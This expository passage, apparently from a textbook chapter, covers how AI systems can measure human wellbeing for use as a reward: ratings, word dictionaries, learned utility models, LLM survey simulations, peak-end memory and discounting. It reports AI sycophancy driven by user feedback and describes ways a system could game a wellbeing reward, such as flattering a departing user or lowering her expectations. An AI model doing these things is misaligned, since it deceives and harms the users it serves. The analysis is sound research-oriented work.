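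Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given before the message was sent couldn't reflect that regret. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to an AI.

Replacing users with other judges may not remove the bias. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred riskier ones. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic concluded in 2024 that people's preference judgements probably contributed to sycophancy in AI assistants.

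### What surveys add

A satisfaction survey can be sent to a random sample of users, including people who never give a thumbs up or down. Suppose 10% of users rate their conversations. Under version A, 80% of the ratings are positive, and half of the users who don't rate would say that the conversation was worthwhile, so 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53% of all users are satisfied. Under version B, 90% of the ratings are positive but only 45% of the other users are satisfied, which gives 49.5% overall. Version B gets better ratings, but the survey would show that more users are satisfied with version A, provided that the people who answer the survey resemble those who don't.

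Milli and colleagues used this approach in their audit of Twitter's recommender system, asking people about every tweet in a small sample instead of waiting for them to react. For political tweets, the answers and time spent on the platform gave opposite results. An engineer could train a predictor on such answers and use it to score posts nobody has been asked about.

A survey can also ask a more useful question than whether someone liked a reply, but the wording can affect the result. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank answers to requests for help with self-discipline. These advisers ranked human advice revised by a language model first when asked which answer was best overall, but ranked revised advice from GPT-4o first when asked which would bring the most long-term benefit.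 Nobody in the comparison followed the advice, so the advisers were predicting long-term benefit, not measuring it. Still, an engineer's choice between the two questions would change the kind of reply a model was trained to give.

Random sampling doesn't correct for people's liking for flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments answered a questionnaire rather than choosing whether to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and they still rated the sycophantic replies more highly. If Ana has just read that her quarrel was entirely Ben's fault, her answer to "How satisfied were you?" will probably reflect her relief. Asking her weeks later whether the advice helped would give her time to find out.

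OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, draws a similar conclusion. It admits that the company focused "too much on short-term feedback" and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a sensible aim, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

### What ratings measure well

Ratings are good at predicting further ratings. Han and colleagues used their classifier to score ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained directly on hearts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried them. A company can therefore predict before releasing a new version whether users will react warmly to it.

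Ratings also correlate with whether people come back. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. If 30% of users would normally return, 8% higher odds raise that to about 31.6%. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and return more often. People may also return without benefiting from the chatbot.

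Hearts mostly measure tone. People give them to encouraging replies and to answers they believe are correct, but the classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend using the classifier to screen new versions only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. This might allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello.

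A thumbs-down is easier to interpret than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong, and an engineer can read the conversation to find out what. If thumbs-down ratings double after an update to Ana's app, the update has probably broken something. An engineer who sees more thumbs-up ratings still has to check whether the advice has improved or only become more flattering.

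## Scoring events with text, video and social media data

A system gets ratings and clicks only after it has acted. To choose well before acting, Ana's app needs scores for events that haven't happened yet, such as a row in the rain or a phone call to Ben. Researchers have trained models to produce such scores from a written description or a video clip. An older, simpler technique scores the text people post online to gauge the mood of whole populations, and its mistakes are easier to see.

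### Averaging the words people post

The Hedonometer scores how happy a text is by averaging ratings of its words. Dodds, Harris and colleagues built its word list by merging the 5,000 most common words from each of Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the New York Times, which gave 10,222 different words (*Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, 2011). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), with 50 ratings per word. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "reunion" 6.96, "the" 4.98, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30.

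The score of a text T is

h(T) = Σ h(w) f(w) / Σ f(w)

where h(w) is the average rating of word w and f(w) is how often it occurs. Suppose Ana posts "The laughter, the food, the reunion!" Her score is (3 × 4.98 + 8.50 + 7.44 + 6.96) / 6 = 6.31. The three uses of "the" pull it towards the middle without telling us anything about her mood, so Dodds and colleagues leave out words rated close to 5. Without "the", she scores 7.63.

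If Ana had posted "No laughter, no food, no reunion", the method would still have counted the same three happy words in full. "No" contributes its own rating, but it can't reverse the rating of the next word. Mistakes like this matter less in a large collection of posts, if they cancel out. Dodds and colleagues applied the method to about 4.6 billion tweets from over 63 million users. They gave a tweet from the White House the same weight as one from a private person, so the result describes what appears on Twitter rather than how any particular group of people feels.

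The ratings are reliable. They correlate at 0.944 with the ratings that students in Florida gave to 1,034 words in an earlier study. But people can agree that "love" is a happy word even if those who write it most often are not especially happy.

### Checking word counts against surveys

Facebook had a similar index, called Gross National Happiness. In *An unobtrusive behavioral model of "gross national happiness"*, Kramer (2010) calculated it from the emotion words of about 100 million users. He measured how many standard deviations each day's use of positive words was above or below its usual level, did the same for negative words, and subtracted the second figure from the first. If positive words are 2 standard deviations above normal on a holiday and negative words are 1 below, the index is 2 − (−1) = 3. The index rose on national holidays, and happier individuals used more positive words.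 But greetings such as "Happy New Year" would raise it on a holiday whatever people felt.

*Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (2014) compared the index with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which an average of 34 Facebook users a day completed over a year. The correlation was negative and not significant.

This was a weaker test than it sounds. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average of 34 people moves by about 0.22 points from day to day by chance alone, which is probably more than a country's life satisfaction changes overnight. Averaging over months cuts the noise to about 0.04 points but leaves only 12 months to compare, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The index might also have tracked mood, which can change while life satisfaction stays the same. Still, the test provided no evidence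 that the index measured wellbeing, which anyone who wanted to use it as a reward would need.

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey across 1,208 American counties. Scores from the Hedonometer's word list correlated with life satisfaction at −0.27, so counties whose tweets used happier words tended to have less satisfied residents. The positive words in LIWC, another popular dictionary for analysing text, correlated at −0.21.

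A few common words caused much of LIWC's error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words it counted, and people used them more in poorer, less happy counties. Removing these three words changed LIWC's correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Some supposedly negative words, such as "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "dangerous", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better educated people use them more. The dictionaries' negative words were still more reliable than their positive words, with larger and more consistent correlations.

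Models trained on data did better than dictionaries, which rely on ratings of isolated words. A trained model learns which patterns of language go with which survey answers or sentence ratings. Jaidka and colleagues' best model learned directly from county tweets and Gallup answers, and its estimates correlated with the survey measures at 0.51 to 0.64. But adjusting for income and education greatly weakened most of the links between language and wellbeing, so the models may partly have been detecting how rich a county was.

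That would be a serious flaw in a reward, because a writing assistant could raise its score by teaching Ana the vocabulary of a prosperous suburb without improving her income or her mood. Differences between counties are also weak evidence about individuals. When Jaidka and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,321 Facebook users, all the trained models' correlations were below 0.25, so they explained at most about 6% of the variation in people's answers. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text data*, by contrast, describes language-based assessment as a promising alternative to traditional surveys. It may be one for comparing large populations, but a system that has to learn what is good for Ana can't rely on county averages.

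### Learning which event is more pleasant

A model can also score what happened to someone instead of the words they used to describe it. HappyDB contains 100,000 happy moments that crowd workers described in their own words, and it shows what kinds of events people mention when asked what made them happy. But it contains no unhappy moments and doesn't rank the happy ones, so a model can't learn from it alone which of two events is better.

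*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset that tests language models on several kinds of moral judgement. For its utilitarianism task, workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, assuming a typical American. One pair compares eating an apple that turns out to be sour with eating a laundry detergent capsule. Seven other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded sets without majority agreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

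The model gives each scenario s a score U(s), and the scores predict the rankings by the same formula that reward models use:

P(s₁ is more pleasant than s₂) = σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Training reduces −ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)) for every pair in which people ranked s₁ higher. If the model gives the apple 1 and the capsule −1, it predicts the human ranking with 88% confidence and the error is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the error is 2.13, and training pushes them towards the correct order. As with a reward model, a large gap between scores means the model is confident about the order, not that one event is much more pleasant than the other.

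Hendrycks and colleagues measured how often the scores ordered a pair correctly. The hard test consists of examples that two smaller models tended to get wrong.

| Method | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Averaging the words | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3 | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

The word-averaging method represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text, instead of giving it a happiness rating. Like the Hedonometer, it ignores word order. It did reasonably well on ordinary pairs but worse than guessing on the hard ones, where superficial cues tend to mislead.

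These results are from 2020, and the language models are tiny or primitive by current standards, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what a model could do today. RoBERTa and ALBERT had to be trained on thousands of pairs, while GPT-3 was given a prompt with a few rated examples, such as a walk in the park (7 out of 10) and a fall down the stairs at school (2), and asked to rate the next event. An engineer can now do the same with any chatbot.

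The researchers discarded sets of scenarios on which people disagreed, so the test measures performance on fairly clear cases. Better accuracy would not remove this limitation. Ana's app has to choose between options like a film and an early night, on which people might well disagree, and rarely faces a choice as clear as the one between an apple and detergent.

### What the published scores measure

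Hendrycks and colleagues published a number of the scores that RoBERTa-large produced, and described some of them as absurd.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning $100,000 | 15.2 |
| Winning $101,101 | 11.5 |
| Saving 1,000,000 lives today | 9.3 |
| Saving 1,000 lives today | 8.8 |
| Hearing that one's mother will give one $10 today | 6.3 |
| Having a cup that is half full | 0.2 |
| Having a cup that is half empty | −1.7 |
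| Seeing lots of starving people | −7.8 |
| Seeing one starving child | −10.9 |

Saving a thousand times as many lives raises the model's score by only half a point. The model also gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher score than a severe car accident. Hendrycks and colleagues call this scope insensitivity, meaning that the score barely changes with the number of people an event affects.

The model certainly made some mistakes here, since nobody would rather win $100,000 than $101,101. But its rankings partly reflect the training data, in which workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, without counting the effects on anyone else. Winning $100,000 might feel better than saving a million strangers, at least for a while. Even a perfect version of this function would measure one person's pleasure and leave out Bentham's "extent", the number of people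 affected.

This affects how we should read the model's answer to the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards three people and someone can pull a lever to send it towards one person instead. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and not pulling it scored −7.9. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this preference is consistent with utilitarianism, but the scores predict which choice would be less unpleasant for the person at the lever. The 3.3-point gap is also smaller than an error the model made elsewhere, when adding $1,101 to a $100,000 prize lowered the score by 3.7 points instead of raising it.

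*Happiness* reprints the trolley scores and adds one for an incident in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. According to the textbook, an assistant with a wellbeing function would have had "information like" a score of −6 for this. The textbook doesn't attribute the −6 to any model, and it appears to be an illustration, so it can't show that a single function would rank a dangerous prank below diverting a train onto someone. The lottery and the million lives are better evidence of this kind of ranking problem because their scores do come from one function.

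The textbook also takes −6 to mean that the action would create negative wellbeing. A function trained only on comparisons can't support that conclusion because its scores, like a reward model's, have no natural zero. An engineer who wants negative scores to mean bad events has to set the zero, for example by asking people which events they consider neither good nor bad and subtracting the average score of those events from every score.

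### Scoring what a viewer sees

A robot or a video recommender may have to score an event without a written description of it. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained models to work directly from video. Their Video to Valence dataset contains 26,670 silent clips of about 14 seconds each. Workers compared pairs of clips and chose the one that was more pleasant to watch. The researchers kept a pair only if at least eight of nine people agreed, a stricter rule than the majority vote in ETHICS.

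The best model ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly. It had first been trained to recognise actions in a different set of videos, and the same type of model without that training ordered only 63.4% correctly. Predicting whether people will enjoy watching a video seems to depend largely on recognising what is happening in it.

On lists of three or four clips, the best model got the whole order right only 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. If it had ordered about 86.7% of the neighbouring pairs in these lists correctly, it would have got at least 60% of the lists right, however its mistakes were distributed. The comparisons within the lists must therefore have been harder. This matters for a planner, which typically has to find the best of many options, not just the better of two.

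Mazeika and colleagues also had workers report which of 27 emotions each clip evoked. A simple statistical model given only how much joy people felt predicted the pleasantness rankings with 51% accuracy, barely above chance. With all 27 emotions, it reached 89.6%. The researchers had deliberately included pairs that evoked similar emotions, which made joy less useful than it would be for random pairs. Even so, the result counts against a reward based only on happy faces, since two events can evoke equal joy but different amounts of fear or disgust.

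The video annotations from Mazeika and colleagues measure how the viewer feels, whereas ETHICS considers how the person in the scenario feels. Suppose Ana capsizes in front of the clubhouse. A clip of it could score well because strangers find it funny, while a description from her point of view should score badly. A video recommender needs the viewers' score, but a rowing coach needs Ana's. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using their emotion annotations in deployed products because the annotators may not represent other cultures or any particular individual.

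### Penalising harmful actions

One cautious way to use an imperfect score is to let it veto actions without rewarding the system for raising it. In this approach, which *Happiness* describes as an artificial conscience, the system keeps its ordinary goal, and a separate model checks what each action would do to people. The check changes each action's Q-value (the total reward the system expects from it) to

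Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if U < τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

where U is the wellbeing score of the expected outcome, τ is the threshold below which an outcome counts as harmful, and λ is the penalty. (The textbook writes the penalty as γ, which is the usual symbol for a discount factor.)

Suppose Ana's app earns rewards when she accepts its suggestions. Rowing outdoors ahead of a thunderstorm has a Q-value of 9 because she rarely refuses a challenge, and using the rowing machine has a Q-value of 7. Their wellbeing scores are −5 and 1. With a threshold of τ = −3 and a penalty of λ = 4, the Q-value of rowing outdoors falls to 5, so the app suggests the machine. With λ = 1, it falls only to 8, and the app still suggests rowing outdoors. The penalty changes the suggestion only if it is larger than the difference between the two Q-values.

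Raising U above the threshold earns the system no extra reward, so it has no incentive to fill Ana's evening with whatever the scoring model overrates. Penalizing only scores below the threshold also uses text models for what they seem to do best, if Jaidka and colleagues' finding that negative words are more trustworthy carries over to events. But an outcome that scores −2.9 incurs no penalty and one that scores −3.1 incurs the full penalty, even though RoBERTa-large's score changed by 1.9 points when the description of a cup changed from half full to half empty.

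Errors become more dangerous when the system has many actions to choose from. Suppose the check misses 5% of harmful actions. If 20 different harmful actions would all earn more reward than any harmless one, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the check is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The system will then choose a harmful action, because one will have the highest remaining Q-value.

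A function like the one from ETHICS scores how good an event is for the narrator, so it might give a good score to "I found a wallet and kept the $500". To check the effect on the wallet's owner, the engineer would have to score the same event again as "I lost my wallet with $500 in it", and do the same for everyone else affected.

Researchers have tested artificial consciences in two collections of games. One is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures that Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues released in 2021, with labels for the morally significant things a player can do. The games often reward theft and violence. Agents with an artificial conscience behaved less immorally than agents without one and scored about as well. The main version of the conscience was based on whether an action was wrong, not how pleasant its outcome was, so these results are better evidence for the penalty method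 than for wellbeing scores.

MACHIAVELLI (2023) is a set of 134 games, with over half a million scenes, in which the player repeatedly chooses how the story continues. Its labels cover power-seeking, ethical violations and harm to people's wellbeing. The study found some tension between collecting rewards and behaving well, but agents could be steered towards less harmful choices while remaining competent. Language models produced the labels, so if a similar model also judges the agent's choices, it may overlook the same harms as they did.

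In both cases, someone wrote the game's text to tell the player what was happening. An app advising Ana would have no such description and would have to predict that she will be on the water when the storm arrives. Without that prediction, even a perfect wellbeing function would not help.

### Asking a language model how satisfied someone is

Language models can also estimate how someone's life is going overall from a list of facts about them. For example, *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the language model DeepSeek to create 2,943 virtual participants whose demographics matched those of a Chinese survey. If such simulations were accurate, they could replace the slow, expensive surveys that wellbeing measurement now depends on.

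In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a profile of each of 64,000 people from 64 countries who had taken part in the World Values Survey. The profiles included age, income, health, religion and trust in the police. The models estimated each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the estimates with the person's own answer.

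The best two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were off by 1.57 points on average, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, by 1.80. Ordinary linear regression was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to 80% of the survey answers, while the language models saw none. The best two models still came within 0.2 points of it, which is arguably impressive. But an engineer needs survey answers to measure a language model's error, and with those answers they could use the regression instead.

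The language models also made systematic errors that the average error does not show. After adjustment for people's circumstances, satisfaction in the surveyed countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models placed nearly all of the countries within half a point of the United States. They missed the high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, even though each profile named the country. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which produce less of the text that language models learn from.

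The models also misjudged what goes with a satisfying life, giving too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people feel. Suppose an app uses one of these models to decide whether to suggest that Ana take an evening course or get help asking for a raise. It would tend to suggest the course too often. The survey can't settle which suggestion is better either, because it shows only that satisfied people tend to have higher incomes, not that a raise would make Ana more satisfied.

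To find out where such errors come from, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told the models about fictional influences on life satisfaction. In one case, they said that listening to unicorn voices went with higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower satisfaction. They then asked about five new influences, worded in gradual steps from the first phrase to the second. For three of the four models, the estimates also changed gradually, and they reversed when the researchers swapped the two original claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed this pattern only weakly. The models had apparently generalised from how similar the phrases were. If they also do this with real events, they could give similar scores to two events described in similar words, even when one is much worse to live through.

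Correcting a known error in a model's estimates can also change its other estimates. When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than elsewhere, its estimates for the region improved but stayed too high. Its errors for Latin America also changed, although the instruction didn't mention that region.

All four models were small or mid-sized and dated from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the sizes of the errors may be out of date. But stronger models still learn mostly from text, and people who write little online remain underrepresented in it.

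The errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower. This happens to some extent with any predictor that has limited information, because its estimates tend toward the middle of the scale, and the regression showed the same pattern less strongly. But it is a problem for a penalty that depends on detecting low wellbeing. If a language model estimates 6 for someone who would answer 3, a penalty with a threshold of 4 will not apply.

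Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that language models are not valid or ethical substitutes for asking people. Their study didn't test whether a model can predict how a person's wellbeing changes after an event, which an engineer would need to know to use the model for training. A model that always overestimates Ana's satisfaction by 2 points could still rank her options correctly, while one whose predictions are right on average could rank them backwards. The engineer could test this by recording the model's predictions before the app makes its suggestions, assigning some of the suggestions at random, and asking people afterwards how they feel.

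## Combining moments and events over time

Even with a perfectly accurate score for every hour of Ana's evening, her app would need a rule for combining those scores into one figure for the evening, or for the year. The training loop adds them up, giving later scores less weight. People seem to judge an experience in another way when they look back on it, and the two methods can rank the same two evenings differently.

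### Adding up moments

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose group introduced the day reconstruction method, wanted to know when it makes sense to add up feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at one moment. They then set three conditions for the total:

- Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
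- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three must rank experiences by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and equals 0 for a neutral moment. The ratings only have to show which moments are better and which are neutral, because v turns them into amounts that one can add. But someone still has to find v by weighing intensity against duration. Suppose Ana rates interval training −4 and walking home in sleet −2. If an hour of intervals is as bad as three hours of sleet, v(−4) is three times v(−2), not twice. Adding the raw ratings works only if they form an interval scale.

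This total doesn't depend on the order of the moments. A week that starts miserably and ends well scores the same as that week in reverse, although people pay particular attention to whether an experience is improving, as Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) note in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*. *Back to Bentham?* addresses such cases by arguing that people's feelings in each moment already reflect what came before. How much someone enjoys a strenuous walk depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer, but her feelings during the walk already include that effect. Similarly, if improvement feels good, it raises the ratings of the later days.

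*Back to Kahneman* argues that this answer works only if the measurements capture every relevant aspect of how a moment feels and each episode is independent of the others it might be combined with. Few episodes may meet these conditions. For example, the score Ana's app gives an hour of rowing on a quiet Tuesday may not apply on an evening when she has just argued with Ben.

Kahneman and his co-authors recommend the sum only where someone has separately decided that feelings are the right thing to judge by.

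### What people remember

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 32 male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half of them did the longer trial first. During both trials, the students turned a knob to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Their average rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds, which most students still found unpleasant.

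The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 seconds more. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the knob, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so rating their discomfort hadn't caused the preference. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, and one remarked that the choice didn't "seem to make much sense."

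Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an unpleasant experience by roughly the average of its worst and last moments (the peak-end rule). They largely ignore how long it lasted (duration neglect).

The same pattern appeared in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of the worst and final ratings correlated at 0.67 with patients' later judgements of the total pain, while the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, correlated at only 0.03. The doctors' ratings of each patient's discomfort showed the same pattern, so an engineer can't avoid the bias by asking an observer to label the whole episode.

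*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a randomised trial of 682 patients, tested whether doctors could use the peak-end rule to improve how patients remembered the procedure. At the end of half of the examinations, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for about another minute, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did. The researchers hoped that better memories would make people more willing to return for another examination.

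In these studies, people passively endured something short. The rule may partly apply to active tasks too, since *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end all helped to predict how much discomfort people remembered from a demanding mental task, while the total did not. But it seems not to hold over longer periods. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they judged a whole day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. If Ana's app asks at bedtime how her day went, her answer may be close to an average of her feelings that day, but if it asks as she closes a conversation, her answer may mostly reflect how the conversation ended.

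### Which number the reward should follow

The cold-water paper describes an earlier experiment in which people saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though its ratings add up to more discomfort (19 rather than 15).

| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
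| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |

A system that minimises the sum will stop after the third rating, but one that minimises either the peak-and-end average or the ordinary average will add five more minutes of pain. An engineer could easily make the mistake of using the ordinary average by averaging wellbeing over the minutes of a session. She can prevent the added pain by comparing equal stretches of time. If the five minutes after the shorter experience are painless, its ratings are 2, 5, 8 and 0, which average 3.75.

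The argument for using the sum is that the extra five minutes hurt. When people compare written descriptions of a long and a short trial, they agree, and almost always choose the short one. A reward based on memory would also teach a system to focus on endings. A chatbot could waste an hour of Ana's evening and still earn a high reward by complimenting her as she leaves.

However, people live with their memories and act on them. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may come back for one that saves her life. Most students who tried both cold-water trials preferred the longer one, and we usually give more weight to choices made from experience. But Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory. They don't settle which of the two preferences should count.

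The sum can include most of what matters about memory if it covers enough time, because the pleasure of looking back and the benefits of a return visit both occur in later moments. It leaves out only the value people place on a good memory for its own sake, which seems a smaller loss than training a system to prolong pain. *Back to Bentham?* suggests a practical compromise in which people are asked separately about the average feeling and the duration. Ana's app already records how long she rowed, so it could ask her how the session felt on average and multiply her answer by the duration.

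### Getting used to things

A sum over a long period also has to allow for adaptation, the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their usual level after a change. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) mentions studies of lottery winners, accident victims, and people who had married or divorced. Most of these studies found that happiness eventually returned to its baseline.

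Suppose a new boat raises Ana's mood by 2 points in the first month, and the effect halves every month after that. Over a year, the effect adds up to about 4 point-months (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …). Physiotherapy for her bad shoulder raises her mood by only 0.5 points, but the effect lasts all year and adds up to 6 point-months. An app that measured her mood only in the first month would rate the boat four times as highly as the physiotherapy.

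Asking Ana to predict the effects might not help. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people systematically mispredict their own feelings because they underestimate how much they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A model that learns from people's rankings of imagined events, such as winning $100,000, probably learns how the first day would feel.

Adaptation to bad events raises a harder problem. If Ana gets used to seeing less of her friends, an app rewarded by the sum of her feelings loses very little reward for having isolated her. A hedonist might accept that result, but an objective list theorist would say that she has lost something important whether or not she still minds. Alternatively, she may feel worse than before but have lowered her standard for calling herself happy.

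### Happiness as outcome minus expectation

One explanation for adaptation is that expectations catch up with events. Daswani and Leike define happiness in a way that builds this in. Their definition is for artificial learning agents, but they also test it on people. At each step,

happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the agent's own estimate of all the rewards still to come. This quantity is the temporal difference error, which many learning algorithms use to correct their estimates. Suppose Ana gets a free coffee, worth 1, just as she hears that her race is off. If the news cuts her estimate of the future from 10 to 4 and γ is 0.9, her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −5.4. She enjoys the coffee, but she is unhappy.

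Daswani and Leike wanted a definition to have four properties:

- Scaling: happiness should not change if someone multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Once the agent has learned the new rewards, the added constant makes no difference, but the multiplier still changes the size of the happiness score, though not its sign.
- Subjectivity: happiness should depend only on what the agent itself knows. The definition satisfies this.
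- Commensurability: one should be able to compare the happiness of different agents. The definition mostly fails here, since it shows whether each agent is happy but not which is happier.
- Agreement: the definition should match data on human happiness.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition against people's happiness ratings, using data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between gambles and guaranteed rewards and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The definition's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up the rewards. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so subtracting it changed little.

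The definition implies that someone who predicts the world correctly has an expected happiness of zero, since her good and bad luck cancel out. That fits adaptation, but it makes happiness in this sense awkward to maximise, because an agent can raise it by expecting very little. If the worst possible reward is −1 per step and γ is 0.9, an endless run of that reward is worth −10. An agent that always expects −11 has a happiness of −1 + 0.9 × (−11) + 11 = 0.1 even when it receives the worst reward. Daswani and Leike note that such an agent would do nothing sensible. In one of their examples, a pessimistic agent never tries the action that would have led to better rewards.

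An app designed to make Ana happy in this sense might therefore tell her that everything will go badly. Whether this works depends on when the app measures her happiness. Suppose she correctly expects a session to be worth 3 to her, and the app persuades her that it will be worth only 1. Ignoring discounting, the warning causes a prediction error of −2 and the session then causes one of +2, so she gains nothing overall. More generally, if every change in her expectations counts, the prediction errors over any period add up to what she got minus what she expected at the start. But if the app measures how she feels only after sessions, it records the pleasant surprise and misses the earlier disappointment.

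### Discounting later wellbeing

The discount factor can reverse the ranking that a careful sum of wellbeing gives. With γ at 0.9 per day, a benefit of 10 that arrives in 21 days counts as 10 × 0.9²¹ = 1.09 today, so a system would choose an immediate benefit of 2 instead. With γ at 0.99, the later benefit counts as 8.1, so the system would choose to wait. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.926.

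*Back to Bentham?* argues against discounting feelings at all. Next month seems less important to a person making a decision today, but the total of her feelings over a period doesn't depend on when anyone assesses it. Discounting also favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harm, including many self-destructive habits. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that most economists consider discounting compatible with rationality, but they think this view comes from looking only at decisions.

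Engineers have other reasons to discount, such as keeping an endless sum finite and giving an action less credit for what happens long afterwards. These reasons concern the calculation and don't imply that Ana's happiness in three weeks matters less. An engineer could instead count every day of the next three months equally and ignore everything after that. That cutoff is also arbitrary, but it doesn't shrink a benefit in the third week by 89%.

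### Advice, three weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured wellbeing over roughly this period. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These versions differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific advice, and whether the model had personal information about the user. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about a hobby or interest. Everyone answered wellbeing questionnaires before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% answered them again two to three weeks later.

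At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The table shows the differences in how much the combined questionnaire score had changed since the start, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All personal advice against hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
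| Advice using personal information against hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

The hobby chat raised people's wellbeing for a while, but by the follow-up, wellbeing in both the hobby and advice groups was roughly back to its starting level. A system trained on the first measurement would learn to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies, while one trained on the follow-up would learn almost no preference between the two. Using personal information in the advice raised wellbeing at the follow-up slightly, by 0.05, but this only made the advice as effective as the hobby chat.

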